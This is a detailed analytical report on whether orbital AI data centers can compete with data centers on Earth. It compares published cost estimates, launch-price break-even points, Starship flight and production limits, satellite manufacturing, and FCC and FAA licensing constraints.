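| 10 kg/kW | $15 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 20 kg/kW | $30 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| 40 kg/kW | $60 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion |

At $1,500/kg, launching even the lightest satellites costs more than everything but the chips at a grid-connected site on Earth. At $100/kg, launch costs 4–16% as much as the chips, and the price of the satellite itself matters more.

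Published estimates of launch cost differ partly because they are based on different masses per kilowatt. Van Berkel uses Musk's goal of 10 kg/kW and calculates that launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion at $200/kg. *Space-Based Data Centers* (2026), a Boston Consulting Group analysis by Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, gives $30 billion at $1,500/kg, which implies 20 kg/kW.

### Who pays for the chips that fail

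To cover chip failures, Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything in orbit except the chips. But the average loss over five years is only about 20%, so 25% more satellites would be enough. This would cut the cost of the $100/kg scenario by about $0.9 billion.

Forethought doesn't charge the orbital operator for the chips on those extra satellites, because it assumes that an operator on Earth would have to buy the same replacements. This may understate the cost of orbit. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a cost model from the research firm SemiAnalysis, budgets $15,802 for servicing about $970,000 of hardware on the ground, or 1.6% of the purchase price. Such a small budget suggests that manufacturers bear most of the cost of failed chips. For orbit, the model adds 20% more of everything, including chips.

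If the orbital operator has to pay for 25% more chips, the extra $6.4 billion per gigawatt raises Forethought's three orbital totals to roughly $52.5, $40.5 and $36.3 billion. Orbit would then cost more than two of the three options on Earth at a launch price of $100/kg, and only $0.5 billion less than the cheapest Earth option at $50/kg. Including the extra chips changes the total more than cutting the launch price of a 20 kg/kW satellite from $250 to $100/kg, which saves $3 billion.

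### The $250/kg break-even for solar power

Forethought also compares the cost of power alone, and finds that solar power in orbit matches off-grid power on Earth at about $250/kg. The calculation is simple. For each kilowatt of continuous power, a Starlink-type array costs $1,198 and weighs 17.56 kg. On the ground, solar panels with 12 hours of batteries and a backup gas turbine cost $5,590. The two are equal when launch costs

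($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56 kg = $250/kg.

The lighter array raises the break-even price to $574/kg. The Starlink-type array breaks even at $1,088/kg when compared with a system on Earth that uses only solar panels and several days of batteries, which costs $20,307 per kilowatt.

These figures make orbit look better than it should because they count the entire cost of the ground system over five years, although most of it should last much longer. If that cost is spread over 20 years, as in the full comparison, the system with gas backup costs about $1,510 per kilowatt for each five-year period, and the break-even price falls to about $18/kg for Starlink-type arrays and $90/kg for lighter ones. Those prices would be about $39/kg and $135/kg if the batteries needed replacing after ten years. Forethought's other comparison, which uses typical prices for power on Earth, gives a similar result.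 Solar power in orbit becomes cheaper than any source on the ground at about $50/kg, when the orbital power costs $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour.

The $250/kg threshold is a poor guide to when orbital data centers will make financial sense, because it applies to a developer who needs off-grid power for just five years and expects the equipment to be worthless afterward.

### What Google compares at $200/kg

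Google's widely quoted threshold of $200/kg comes from a narrower comparison, between the cost of launching a satellite and the cost of buying electricity on Earth. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues start from the 575 kg Starlink V2 mini, which they estimate has 28.3 kW of solar power and a life of five years:

575 kg × $200/kg ÷ 28.3 kW ÷ 5 years ≈ $810 per kW per year.

They compare this with $570 to $3,000 per kW per year for electricity at US data centers. That range assumes 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 9 to 40% for cooling and other overheads. The lower half of the range is more relevant because AI companies tend to build where power is cheap. Nishball and colleagues use 8.7 cents and 35% overhead, which comes to about $1,030 per kW per year.

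Launch cost also depends heavily on a satellite's mass per kilowatt. At $200/kg, launch costs $400 per kW per year for a 10 kg/kW satellite and $1,600 for a 40 kg/kW one. Google's researchers calculate $7,500 for OneWeb's satellites, which generate little power for their mass.

The comparison leaves out the cost of making the satellite. At $5 per watt, which Starcloud hopes to achieve, the satellite adds $1,000 per kW per year, more than the launch does. At $22 per watt, an estimate for current Starlink satellites, it adds $4,400. The comparison also leaves out the building on Earth, with its cooling and electrical equipment, which adds about $835 per kW per year over 15 years, based on Nishball and colleagues' figures. With both included, orbit would cost roughly $1,810 per kW per year and Earth $1,865 if satellites cost $5 per watt. At $22 per watt, orbit would cost almost three times as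 much as Earth. Neither result includes spares or interest.

Google's researchers say their study is not a full economic analysis. *The $200/kg Threshold* points out that people still repeat the $200/kg figure as though it proved that orbital data centers would cost less than those on Earth.

### Starcloud's cost claims

*Why we should train AI in space*, by Starcloud founders Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024), compares the costs of a 40 MW cluster on land and in space over ten years. The estimated total on land is $167 million, with $140 million for electricity, $7 million for cooling and $20 million for backup power. The estimated total in space is $8.2 million, with $2 million for a solar array, $5 million for one launch and $1.2 million for radiation shielding.

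This twentyfold difference excludes the chips, which the white paper assumes cost the same in both places. At Forethought's price, computers for 40 MW cost about $1 billion, and an operator would probably buy them twice in ten years. Orbit would therefore save only about 7% of the total cost, even if every number in the white paper were right.

Several of the numbers are too low. The single launch allows only 2.5 kg/kW for the whole satellite, and the shielding alone would take up 1 kg/kW of that. Later in the white paper, Feilden and colleagues put the solar arrays and radiators on separate launches, which their table doesn't include. They also use a launch cost of $30/kg for the shielding, although launching 100 tonnes for $5 million works out to $50/kg. They price the solar array at $2 million, but it would cost $30 to $48 million at Forethought's hardware costs. They also assume that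 the body of a satellite costs about the same as a building.

Changing only the assumed mass, array cost and lifetime removes most of orbit's cost advantage. At 20 kg/kW, a 40 MW cluster weighs 800 tonnes and costs $40 million to launch at $50/kg. Light solar arrays add $30 million. Buying the arrays and launching the cluster twice in ten years costs $140 million, excluding radiators and spares, which is close to the $167 million on land. Forethought also judged Starcloud's published costs too optimistic, though it acknowledged that the company might have undisclosed engineering tricks.

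Johnston has since given less extreme figures. In an interview for McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, he said that orbit becomes competitive at launch prices of about $500/kg, because infrastructure there could cost under $5 million per megawatt, compared with $12 to $15 million in the United States. Starcloud is aiming for 70 watts per kilogram, or 14.3 kg/kW. Launching that mass at $500/kg would cost $7.1 million per megawatt, bringing the total to about $12.1 million, near the low end of the US range. But unlike a building on Earth, the satellite would need replacing after about five years.

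### Estimates of three or four times the cost

By most independent estimates from 2026, a data center in orbit would cost much more than one on Earth at present prices. Nishball and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown, comparing the cost of a small satellite that uses 30.5 kW and has 16 Nvidia B300 chips with the cost of the same servers on the ground.

| Cost per chip per hour | Orbit | Earth |
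|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $2.00 | $1.81 |
| Satellite and launch, or building and power equipment | $6.29 | $0.36 |
| Running costs | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Spares and downtime | $2.27 | $0.12 |
| Total (rounded) | $10.91 | $2.49 |

An orbital data center costs 4.4 times as much as one on Earth. The satellite and its launch cost $3.1 million. Launch accounts for $1.6 million of that, and the satellite for $1.5 million, or about $49 per watt, which is ten times Starcloud's target. Financing adds to the gap, because Nishball and colleagues assume that investors would want a 15% annual return on an unproven satellite but 10.3% on a data center on Earth. At 15%, payments over five years total 43% more than the purchase price.

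By their figures, even if launch were free and nothing else changed, computing in orbit would still cost about $6.80 per chip per hour, 2.7 times as much as on Earth. The cost is that high partly because the example is so small. A company building thousands of satellites would pay much less for each.

Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, published an online calculator that gives a similar ratio. With its standard settings, the cost of a gigawatt over five years is $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on Earth, excluding chips, according to *Data centres in space* (2026), an article in The Economist. The orbital figure is based on a launch price of $500/kg, a mass of 27 kg/kW and a satellite cost of $22 per watt. His earlier estimate for orbit, in an article excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation, was $42.4 billion, almost three times the cost on Earth.

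Using Starcloud's figures for mass and satellite cost lowers the calculator's orbital total from $51.1 billion to $16.7 billion. Also cutting launch costs to $200/kg lowers it to $12.1 billion, and reducing annual chip failures from 9% to 5% lowers it to $11.1 billion. Assumptions from Starcloud, which sells orbital data centers, are thus enough to take the orbital option from about three times the cost of a data center on Earth to slightly cheaper.

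Elbert and colleagues estimate that a data center in orbit would today cost $660 to $750 million per megawatt over 20 years, 2.5 to 3 times as much as the $230 to $300 million for one on Earth. Chips make up about half of the orbital total, at $330 to $375 million, which is more than the entire cost on Earth. The researchers must therefore assume that a data center in orbit needs many more chips, presumably because a satellite failure can waste all the chips on board. If launch were two-thirds cheaper and satellites were half as heavy, the orbital data center would cost 1.8 times as much as one on Earth at a 30% satellite failure rate, and 1.5 times as much at 10%. In their most favorable case, it would still cost 10% more.

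### Why the estimates differ

Many of the highest ratios exclude the cost of chips. The table adds Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion per gigawatt to both the orbital and Earth costs when an estimate leaves chips out.

| Estimate | Launch price | Orbit compared with Earth, as published | With chips included |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) | Present | 4.5 times | 2.4 times |
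| McCalip's standard settings | $500/kg | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| McCalip's calculator with Starcloud's figures | $500/kg | 1.05 times | 1.02 times |
| Nishball and colleagues | About $1,400–1,800/kg | 4.4 times | Already included |
| Elbert and colleagues | $1,500/kg | 2.5–3 times | Already included |
| Forethought | $250/kg | 1.1–1.3 times | Already included |

Launch price accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Forethought is more optimistic than the consultants mainly because it uses launch prices for a future Starship, while they use prices for today's rockets. If Forethought's most expensive orbital scenario used a launch price of $1,500/kg instead of $250/kg, and its satellites weighed 40 kg/kW, the total would rise to about $117 billion, roughly three times the cost on Earth.

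Some analysts use SpaceX's own launch cost, while others use the price it charges. Bain & Company's *Orbital data centers beyond the grid* estimates that an orbital data center costs only about 50% more than one on Earth today, based on a cost to SpaceX of around $600/kg for a Falcon 9 launch. For a 20 kg/kW satellite, launch then costs $12 billion per gigawatt, instead of $30 billion at the price SpaceX charges. The report still concludes that launch costs have to fall to $50 to $100/kg for orbit to compete.

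The cost of building satellites is the other large uncertainty. Estimates range from less than $5 per watt at Starcloud to $22 for Starlink and about $49 for the small satellite in *To Boldly Go*. Starcloud's argument for a low figure is reasonable up to a point, since an AI satellite doesn't need Starlink's expensive antennas. But it does need large radiators, and nobody has yet mass-produced such satellites.

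Forecasts differ on when orbital data centers will cost the same as those on Earth. Nishball and colleagues expect them to cost about 30% more in the early 2030s and the same in about 2040. They expect near-parity in the early 2030s only if growth in data centers on Earth peaks in 2028. Elbert and colleagues expect orbital data centers to cost about 1.5 times as much a decade from now. Forethought thinks they could match the cost of today's data centers in three to five years if Starship stays on schedule.

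### The launch price at which orbit breaks even

No single launch price makes orbit competitive, because the answer depends on the mass and cost of the satellite. A grid-connected data center costs about $12,000 per kilowatt over five years, excluding chips. With 25% spare capacity in orbit, the two cost the same when

launch price = ($12,000 ÷ 1.25 − satellite cost per kW) ÷ mass per kW.

The table assumes that both operators spend the same amount on chips.

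| Satellite cost, without chips | 10 kg/kW | 20 kg/kW | 40 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 per watt | $660/kg | $330/kg | $165/kg |
| $5 per watt | $460/kg | $230/kg | $115/kg |
| $8 per watt | $160/kg | $80/kg | $40/kg |
| $22 per watt | Never | Never | Never |

A 20 kg/kW satellite that costs $5 to $8 per watt breaks even at a launch price between $80 and $230/kg. SpaceX's own launch cost could plausibly reach the upper part of that range in the first years of routine reuse. A customer paying SpaceX's price would probably need satellites that are both lighter and cheaper.

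If the orbital operator also pays for the chips on its spare satellites, the limits become much tighter. Satellites would have to cost less than about $4.50 per watt even if launch were free. At $3 per watt and 20 kg/kW, launch would have to cost no more than $74/kg. Whether orbital data centers can compete on cost may depend as much on chip reliability and the cost of manufacturing satellites as on Starship's launch price.

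### How much free sunlight can save

Chips and servers make up 60 to 70% of the total cost in Forethought's three scenarios for data centers on Earth. Van Berkel cites an Epoch AI analysis that also puts servers at 60% of the cost of owning a gigawatt data center. Moving to orbit can't reduce this cost and may increase it.

Electricity is a much smaller part of the cost. Van Berkel puts the energy cost of a gigawatt at about $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years, which is 8% of Forethought's total for a grid-connected site. In Nishball and colleagues' figures, electricity is about 18 cents of the $2.37 hourly cost of one chip on the ground before spares, also 8%. Free power alone would therefore save less than a tenth of the total. An orbital data center also avoids the cost of buildings, chillers and most staff, but it adds the cost of satellites. Even at a launch price of $50/kg,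 Forethought's lowest orbital total is only 18 to 29% below its totals for Earth, and that leaves out the cost of spare chips.

A saving of that size would matter to a company spending tens of billions of dollars, but it depends on several uncertain assumptions. Choosing the right chips could easily matter more than choosing the cheaper location, because chips improve so fast.

Getting the computing sooner could be worth the extra cost of orbit. Nishball and colleagues estimate that bringing 200 MW online six months early is worth $400 to $500 million. At that rate, bringing a gigawatt online a year early would be worth $4 to $5 billion. Forethought estimates that at a launch price of $250/kg, orbit costs $10.6 billion more than a grid-connected site. An operator could justify paying that if the satellites were ready two to three years before the grid connection.

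But a developer on Earth can also pay to avoid the queue by using solar power with enough batteries, which needs no grid connection or gas turbine. Forethought puts the extra cost at $4.9 billion per gigawatt over five years. In the same model, on-site solar with gas backup costs slightly less than grid power, as long as the developer can get a turbine. An orbital program would be worth its higher price only if it delivered gigawatts of capacity sooner than developers could build these sites, or kept adding capacity after suitable land, equipment and local consent ran short.

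## How many gigawatts a year could be launched

Whether orbit can add computing faster than builders on the ground depends first on how much hardware rockets can lift. The capacity launched each year is

gigawatts = flights × payload in tonnes ÷ (1,000 × mass per kilowatt).

The table gives the number of Starship flights needed to launch one gigawatt.

| Payload per flight | 10 kg/kW | 20 kg/kW | 40 kg/kW |
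|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 150 tonnes | 67 | 133 | 267 |
| 100 tonnes | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 52 tonnes (Flight 14) | 192 | 385 | 769 |

The calculations below assume a payload of 150 tonnes per flight, as Forethought does, which is generous. The current Starship is designed to carry 100 tonnes, and launching to a sun-synchronous orbit could reduce that to 75, which would double the number of flights. The cargo bay may also fill up before the load reaches the weight limit. At 2.4 tonnes each, 62 AI1 satellites would make up a 150-tonne load. If only 26 fit, which is how many Starlink satellites Flight 14 carried, launching a gigawatt would take 320 flights.

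Launching even one gigawatt a year would require a big increase in the mass sent to orbit. SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes in 2025, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts the company's share of all mass sent to orbit since 2023 at more than 80% a year. The world therefore launched at most about 2,800 tonnes in 2025, a seventh of what a gigawatt weighs at 20 kg/kW. Falcon 9 can't launch enough to make up the difference, since Bain & Company estimates that a gigawatt would take roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 flights and SpaceX made about 165 Falcon flights in 2025.

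### Musk's targets in gigawatts

Musk's goal of 100 GW a year assumes launching a million tonnes a year. That mass would provide only 50 GW at 20 kg/kW, or 25 GW at 40 kg/kW. Musk is targeting 10,000 Starship flights a year by 2030, according to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, and Universe Today quotes him describing hourly launches that each carry 200 tons. The table compares these goals with two lower flight rates.

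| Flight rate | Tonnes a year | GW at 10 kg/kW | GW at 20 kg/kW | GW at 40 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's path to $200/kg: 180 flights of 200 tonnes | 36,000 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Forethought's slow scenario: 1,095 flights of 150 tonnes | 164,000 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Musk's million tonnes | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 10,000 flights of 150 tonnes | 1,500,000 | 150 | 75 | 38 |
| One flight an hour with 200 tonnes | 1,750,000 | 175 | 88 | 44 |

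Launch could become fairly cheap while orbital computing stays small, because the flight rate assumed in Google's price forecast would add less than 4 GW a year even with the lightest satellites.

Starship will have flown five times in 2026 if the December flight goes ahead. Reaching 10,000 flights in 2030 would require nearly seven times as many flights each year as the year before. Falcon's launches took five years to grow that much, from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025. (Forethought gives these figures as rockets produced, but they match Falcon's launches, most of which reused a booster.) A new rocket's flight rate can grow quickly from a handful a year, so the first sevenfold increase is believable. The last one, from about 1,500 flights to 10,000 in a single year, would be unprecedented in spaceflight.

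Musk has also written about launching a terawatt a year from Earth. At 10 kg/kW, that would take a flight carrying 150 tonnes every eight minutes. But SpaceX warns in its prospectus, quoted by van Berkel, that the timeline for even 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine."

### Forethought's slow and fast scenarios

Forethought works out flight rates from the number of ships and the time each one needs between flights:

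flights a year = ships × 365 ÷ days between flights.

In the slow scenario, Starship doesn't achieve rapid reuse until mid-2030. Three factories have built 18 ships by 2031, and each ship flies every six days, so 1,095 flights launch about 4 GW that year.

In the fast scenario, Starship begins deploying Starlink V3 satellites in 2026, a step it took in September, and achieves rapid reuse in 2027. By early 2028, SpaceX has at least 48 ships, each able to fly once a day. The growing fleet makes more than 10,000 flights that year, and up to 100 GW is operating in orbit by the end of 2030.

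The slow scenario implies 41 kg/kW. The fast one implies about the same, 45 kg/kW, if its 2028 rate of 10,000 flights a year, each carrying 150 tonnes, continues for three years to reach the 100 GW total in 2030. Dividing the 100 GW among the 2028 flights alone would give 15 kg/kW, but those flights would launch only part of the total. At 41 kg/kW, 10,000 flights a year carry roughly 37 GW.

Even the slow scenario is somewhat optimistic. SpaceX's fastest reflight so far was of a Falcon booster, after nine days. If the 18 ships averaged nine days between flights, they would make 730 flights a year and launch 2.7 GW. At 30 days, they would launch 0.8 GW.

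Both scenarios also need ships that can be reused many times. In a year, each of the 18 ships in the slow scenario would fly about 61 times to make 1,095 flights in total, and each of the 48 ships in the fast one would fly about 208 times to make 10,000. Forethought's own cost estimate of about $50/kg assumes that a ship lasts for 25 flights. With that lifespan, SpaceX would use up 44 ships a year in the slow scenario and 400 in the fast one.

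### Building enough ships

At low flight rates, SpaceX needs only a few ships, and the time between flights determines how many. At high rates, the larger problem is building new ships as fast as the old ones wear out. The table assumes 20 kg/kW and 150 tonnes per flight.

| | 1 GW a year | 10 GW a year | 100 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | 133 | 1,333 | 13,333 |
| Ships in use, flying daily | 1 | 4 | 37 |
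| Ships in use, flying every 6 days | 3 | 22 | 219 |
| Ships in use, flying every 30 days | 11 | 110 | 1,096 |
| New ships a year if each lasts 25 flights | 5 | 53 | 533 |
| New ships a year if each lasts 100 flights | 1 | 13 | 133 |

SpaceX's main production building in Texas, the Gigabay, is due for completion in December 2026. Teslarati reports a goal of up to 1,000 Starships a year there, while Forethought cites an eventual goal of about 365. The Gigabay will add 24 work cells for building and refurbishing rockets. Making 1,000 a year would require each cell to finish a rocket every nine days and do no refurbishment. Boeing, after decades of practice, builds 38 to 42 of its 737 airliners a month, or close to 500 a year, so 500 Starships a year would take a production line on that scale. Starship has a simpler steel structure and fewer parts than a 737, so 50 a year looks reachable once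 the design stops changing.

Computing satellites will also have to share these ships with Starlink. If Starlink V3 satellites weigh 2 tonnes each and last five years, keeping 100,000 of them in orbit would require launching 40,000 tonnes a year, or 267 flights.

### Pads and launch windows

SpaceX plans to build its largest spaceport on the Louisiana coast. Construction of the $100 billion site should start in 2027, and the first launch could come as early as 2029 (Hong 2026, *SpaceX says it's building its largest spaceport yet*). The plan is for ten pads, although Musk expects more than a dozen launch towers and over 30 flights a day. Basenor's *SpaceX Now Building 17 Starship Pads Targeting 15,000+ Launches a Year* counts 17 pads across all SpaceX sites and puts their theoretical limit at 15,000 flights a year.

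Thirty flights a day from 12 towers would mean one launch from each tower every 9.6 hours, and the towers would also have to catch the returning boosters and ships between launches. In 2025 SpaceX launched Falcon from each of three pads about once every six and a half days.

The fast scenario is hard to reconcile with the available launch pads and approvals. It requires more than 10,000 flights in 2028, a year before the Louisiana site could open. By Basenor's count, that leaves about seven pads in Texas and Florida, and each would have to launch every six hours. SpaceX's current approvals allow 145 flights a year.

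Launches to the dawn-dusk orbit would also bunch into two short windows a day, around local sunrise and sunset. A rocket can reach the orbit efficiently only then, when the Earth's rotation carries the launch site under it. Each hour of delay turns the orbit 15 degrees away from the line between day and night, so the satellites spend more time in shadow. If each pad could launch once per window, Louisiana's ten pads could support 20 such flights a day, or 7,300 a year. Rockets could carry other payloads between windows.

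Orbital geometry also limits when ships can return. Their orbit passes close to the launch site about every 12 hours, so SpaceX's target of three flights a day is plausible for a booster but hardly for a ship on this route. The ship's limit is probably close to one flight a day.

### Propellant and the energy balance

Fueling 10,000 Starship flights a year would require a lot of construction, but the raw materials are plentiful. Forethought estimates that each flight uses 4,500 tonnes of propellant. Somewhat more than a fifth of that is methane and the rest is liquid oxygen, so the flights would burn roughly 10 million tonnes of methane a year, a little over 1% of US natural gas production. The oxygen would require more new equipment than the methane. Separating and liquefying 35 million tonnes a year, at around half a kilowatt-hour per kilogram, would take about 2 GW of continuous electricity.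 The Louisiana plan includes a propellant plant and its own power generation, and the state has plenty of gas.

A rocket that burns this much fuel might seem likely to use more energy than its cargo ever collects. The methane in one flight, roughly 1,000 tonnes, holds about 14 GWh of heat. At 20 kg/kW, the flight carries 7.5 MW of satellites, which over five years at a capacity factor of 95% supply

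7.5 MW × 0.95 × 43,800 hours ≈ 310 GWh.

That is about 22 times the heat in the fuel, and the satellites produce as much energy as that heat in less than three months. A power plant that turned half the heat into electricity could run the same computers for only 39 days. The five-year total would be about 620 GWh in the 10 kg/kW case and 155 GWh in the 40 kg/kW case. Making the oxygen for the flight adds nearly 2 GWh to the energy used. Making the solar cells may take about as much energy as the launch, but even with the oxygen and cells included, the satellites clearly produce more energy than they require.

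Bargatin and colleagues reach a similar result with almost twice as much propellant per kilogram launched as in Forethought's figures. They estimate that launching one of their 10 kg computing units to a 1,600 km orbit takes 120 kg of methane and 440 kg of oxygen. The unit supplies 2 kW, so in about five weeks it would produce as much energy as burning the methane releases.

### Building the satellites

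SpaceX's plant in Redmond, Washington, makes roughly 70 Starlink satellites a week, according to Universe Today, and SpaceX launched about 2,500 in 2025. No other company has made as many satellites. Launching a gigawatt of AI1 satellites a year would require making 160 a week, each far larger than a current Starlink. At 100 GW a year, SpaceX would have to finish one every 38 seconds.

SpaceX will build the AI satellites at its Gigasat factory in Bastrop, Texas. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* reports a target of 1 GW a year by late 2027, followed by a tenfold increase every year. SpaceX promises only "thousands of AI satellites starting as soon as late 2027." On the reported schedule, the factory would reach 100 GW a year in late 2029, when the Louisiana pads might have only just opened. Even if the factory kept to that schedule, satellites would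 pile up on the ground, so the tenfold growth can't be a realistic plan for deployment.

Solar cells are the easiest component to scale up. Each gigawatt of computing needs 1.6 GW of cells to allow for eclipses and wear. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026) describes permit filings for a plant in Bastrop that would make 10 GW of cells a year, enough for about 6 GW of computing. Launching 100 GW of computing a year would require 160 GW of cells a year. Factories worldwide, mostly in China, already make several times that, although SpaceX would still have to turn the cells into lightweight folding arrays.

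Assembling the arrays looks harder. In *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, Marcy (2026) calculates that 5 GW takes 15 km² of panels, or 3 km² per gigawatt, assuming 25% efficient cells and no allowance for gaps or wear. With Forethought's Starlink-type panels, a gigawatt takes 8.1 km². Marcy puts the panel area of a current Starlink satellite at 105 m², so all those launched in 2025 carried about 0.26 km². At 8.1 km² per gigawatt, launching one gigawatt a year would take 31 times that area.

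Radiators have no comparable production line. By Forethought's figures, a gigawatt needs 1.2 to 1.6 km² of radiators, and at 100 GW a year the carbon-fiber panels would weigh roughly 180,000 to 380,000 tonnes. The world uses somewhat more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon fiber a year, and only a small part of it is the kind that conducts heat well. A program of that size would have to expand carbon-fiber production several times over or switch to metal radiators, which would increase the mass per kilowatt.

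Laser terminals fall in between. Each of Van Berkel's gigawatt constellations needs 32,000 to 48,000 terminals, at four to six per satellite. Starlink satellites carry about three each, so SpaceX probably installed around 7,500 in 2025. Launching one gigawatt a year would take roughly five times as many, which is ordinary growth for a factory, but 100 GW a year would take several million.

Forethought doesn't expect the supply chain to be a major bottleneck, because companies have years to prepare while Starship matures. That is reasonable for the first few gigawatts but much less convincing for 100 GW a year, since nobody will build factories on that scale until the first satellites have succeeded.

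### Replacing satellites every five years

If satellites last five years, the fleet can't grow beyond five times the yearly launch rate. If SpaceX launched 4 GW every year, as in Forethought's slow scenario, the fleet would reach 20 GW and stop growing, because from the sixth year on new satellites would only replace old ones. Maintaining a 100 GW fleet would require launching 20 GW a year.

| Mass per kilowatt | Tonnes a year | Flights a year at 150 tonnes |
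|---|---|---|
| 10 kg/kW | 200,000 | 1,333 |
| 20 kg/kW | 400,000 | 2,667 |
| 40 kg/kW | 800,000 | 5,333 |

Making up for failed chips raises these numbers by another quarter, so the fleet needs 25 GW of launches a year.

Repairing satellites in orbit would reduce launch traffic only for heavy satellites. By Turyshev's estimates, a 100 GW fleet would need around 40 million robotic repairs and upgrades a year.

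Replacements make up a small share of launches while the fleet grows quickly, because the satellites due for retirement date from when fewer were launched each year. Replacement also brings in newer chips, so a fleet held at 100 GW would still gain computing capacity.

### What limits growth at 1, 10 and 100 GW a year

At 1 GW a year, the limit is ship reuse. Launching that much with 20 kg/kW satellites would take 133 flights a year, fewer than Falcon made in 2025, and two or three pads could handle them. Without reuse, SpaceX would have to build 133 ships a year. If reuse works, a new satellite factory would still have to make about 23 AI1s a day, and reaching that rate may well take longer than reaching the flight rate.

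At 10 GW a year, the time between flights and how long each ship lasts matter most. SpaceX would need 22 ships if each flew every six days, but 110 if each spent a month in repair between flights. It would also have to build 228 satellites a day. Launch pads would be tight but not the main obstacle, since four could handle the flights at one launch a day each.

At 100 GW a year, nearly every step would fall short, starting with the launch pads. Launching that much would take 37 pads at one launch a day each, more than twice the 17 that Basenor counts, and two launches a day would still take 19. Making the radiators would require a materials industry that doesn't exist yet. AI chips may run out even sooner, and Forethought expects them to become the tightest limit. Cutting the satellites' mass from 20 to 10 kg/kW would halve the number of flights, ships and pads needed, so lighter satellites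 would probably raise the annual launch limit sooner than another spaceport the size of the one in Louisiana.

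## Licences, collisions, pollution and attack as limits on scale

A US company needs two kinds of federal approval for orbital data centers. The FCC licenses the satellites' radio links and sets deadlines for deploying them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses rocket launches and landings after reviewing public safety, national security, insurance and environmental effects. SpaceX now has FCC approval for a million satellites, but it can launch only about a gigawatt of capacity a year under the limits on Starship flights.

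### The FCC's approval of Starmind

SpaceX applied for a license for its million-satellite orbital data center constellation on January 30, 2026, and the FCC approved the application on November 25 in order DA 26-1273. The license covers altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km and lets the satellites use radio only for backup and emergencies, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and it must stop transmitting at once if its signals cause documented harm.

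SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its usual deployment deadlines. The FCC still set four, all on November 25, as Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

| Year | Satellites required | Power at 100 to 150 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 0.1–0.15 MW |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 10–15 GW |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 50–75 GW |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 100–150 GW |

If each satellite averages 120 kW, as AI1 does, the satellites needed to meet the 2035 requirement would total 12 GW. At 20 kg/kW, they would weigh 240,000 tonnes and take 1,600 Starship flights of 150 tonnes each to launch.

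The deadlines are lenient. The FCC normally gives an operator six years to launch half of a constellation and nine years to finish it, while SpaceX has 12 and 14. Operators can also ask for more time, as Amazon did after launching only 180 of the 3,236 satellites in its first license, according to SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to objectors. SpaceX could have just one satellite in orbit until late 2035 and still comply, so the deadlines are weak evidence of when orbital computing will arrive.

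The FCC postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to move old satellites from orbits above 600 km into higher "graveyard" orbits instead of letting them burn up, according to AiSeek's *FCC authorizes up to 1 million SpaceX Starmind satellites* (2026). The FCC had been more cautious about orbits above 600 km in January, when it deferred a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites meant for them (SatNews, 2026).

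### How many Starships may fly

Forethought puts the limit on Starship at 145 flights a year: 25 at Starbase in Texas, and 44 at Launch Complex 39A and 76 at Space Launch Complex 37, both in Florida. The figure of 76 is less certain than the others because, in October, *Proposal* (Bower, 2026) still described those flights as part of a license application to the FAA.

The total has not changed, but SpaceX has asked for a large increase at Starbase. The FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site* describes a first phase of up to 100 launches a year and a second of up to 456. The FAA opened its environmental review on October 14 and is taking comments until December 7, but has not yet produced a draft. The previous review, which raised the limit to 25, took about nine months from the first draft to the final assessment.

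The table assumes 150 tonnes per flight. At 100 tonnes, every figure would be a third lower.

| Flights a year | GW at 10 kg/kW | GW at 20 kg/kW | GW at 40 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbase now: 25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All three sites now: 145 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| With 100 at Starbase: 220 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| With 456 at Starbase: 576 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Even with the full increase, SpaceX would fall well short of the 1,333 flights a year needed to launch 10 GW a year at 20 kg/kW. To reach that rate, it would need the planned Louisiana spaceport, and approvals for that site too.

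The FAA is trying to make such approvals easier. In July it proposed easing environmental reviews of commercial launches (Pawlyk, 2026, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*). The rule would let the agency waive requirements of 13 federal laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act, according to Johnson (2026) in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*. Johnson, who opposes the rule, points out that the FAA's forecasts range from 500 to 10,000 launches a year. The rule's effects are hard to assess without knowing which forecast is closer.

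Airspace would still limit launches even if environmental laws were waived. The FAA closes airspace around each launch and landing, and Starship's new routes over the US mainland could affect thousands of airline flights a year, according to Flying's *FAA Greenlights New SpaceX Starship Trajectories Over U.S. Mainland*. At 456 launches a year, all on weekdays as SpaceX proposes, Starbase would average nearly two launches and four landings per weekday.

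### Does orbit escape permitting?

Forethought writes that orbital data centers "sidestep terrestrial permitting entirely." This is largely true of the satellites. The FCC took ten months to approve up to a million of them, while a developer building on Earth needs new permits for every site.

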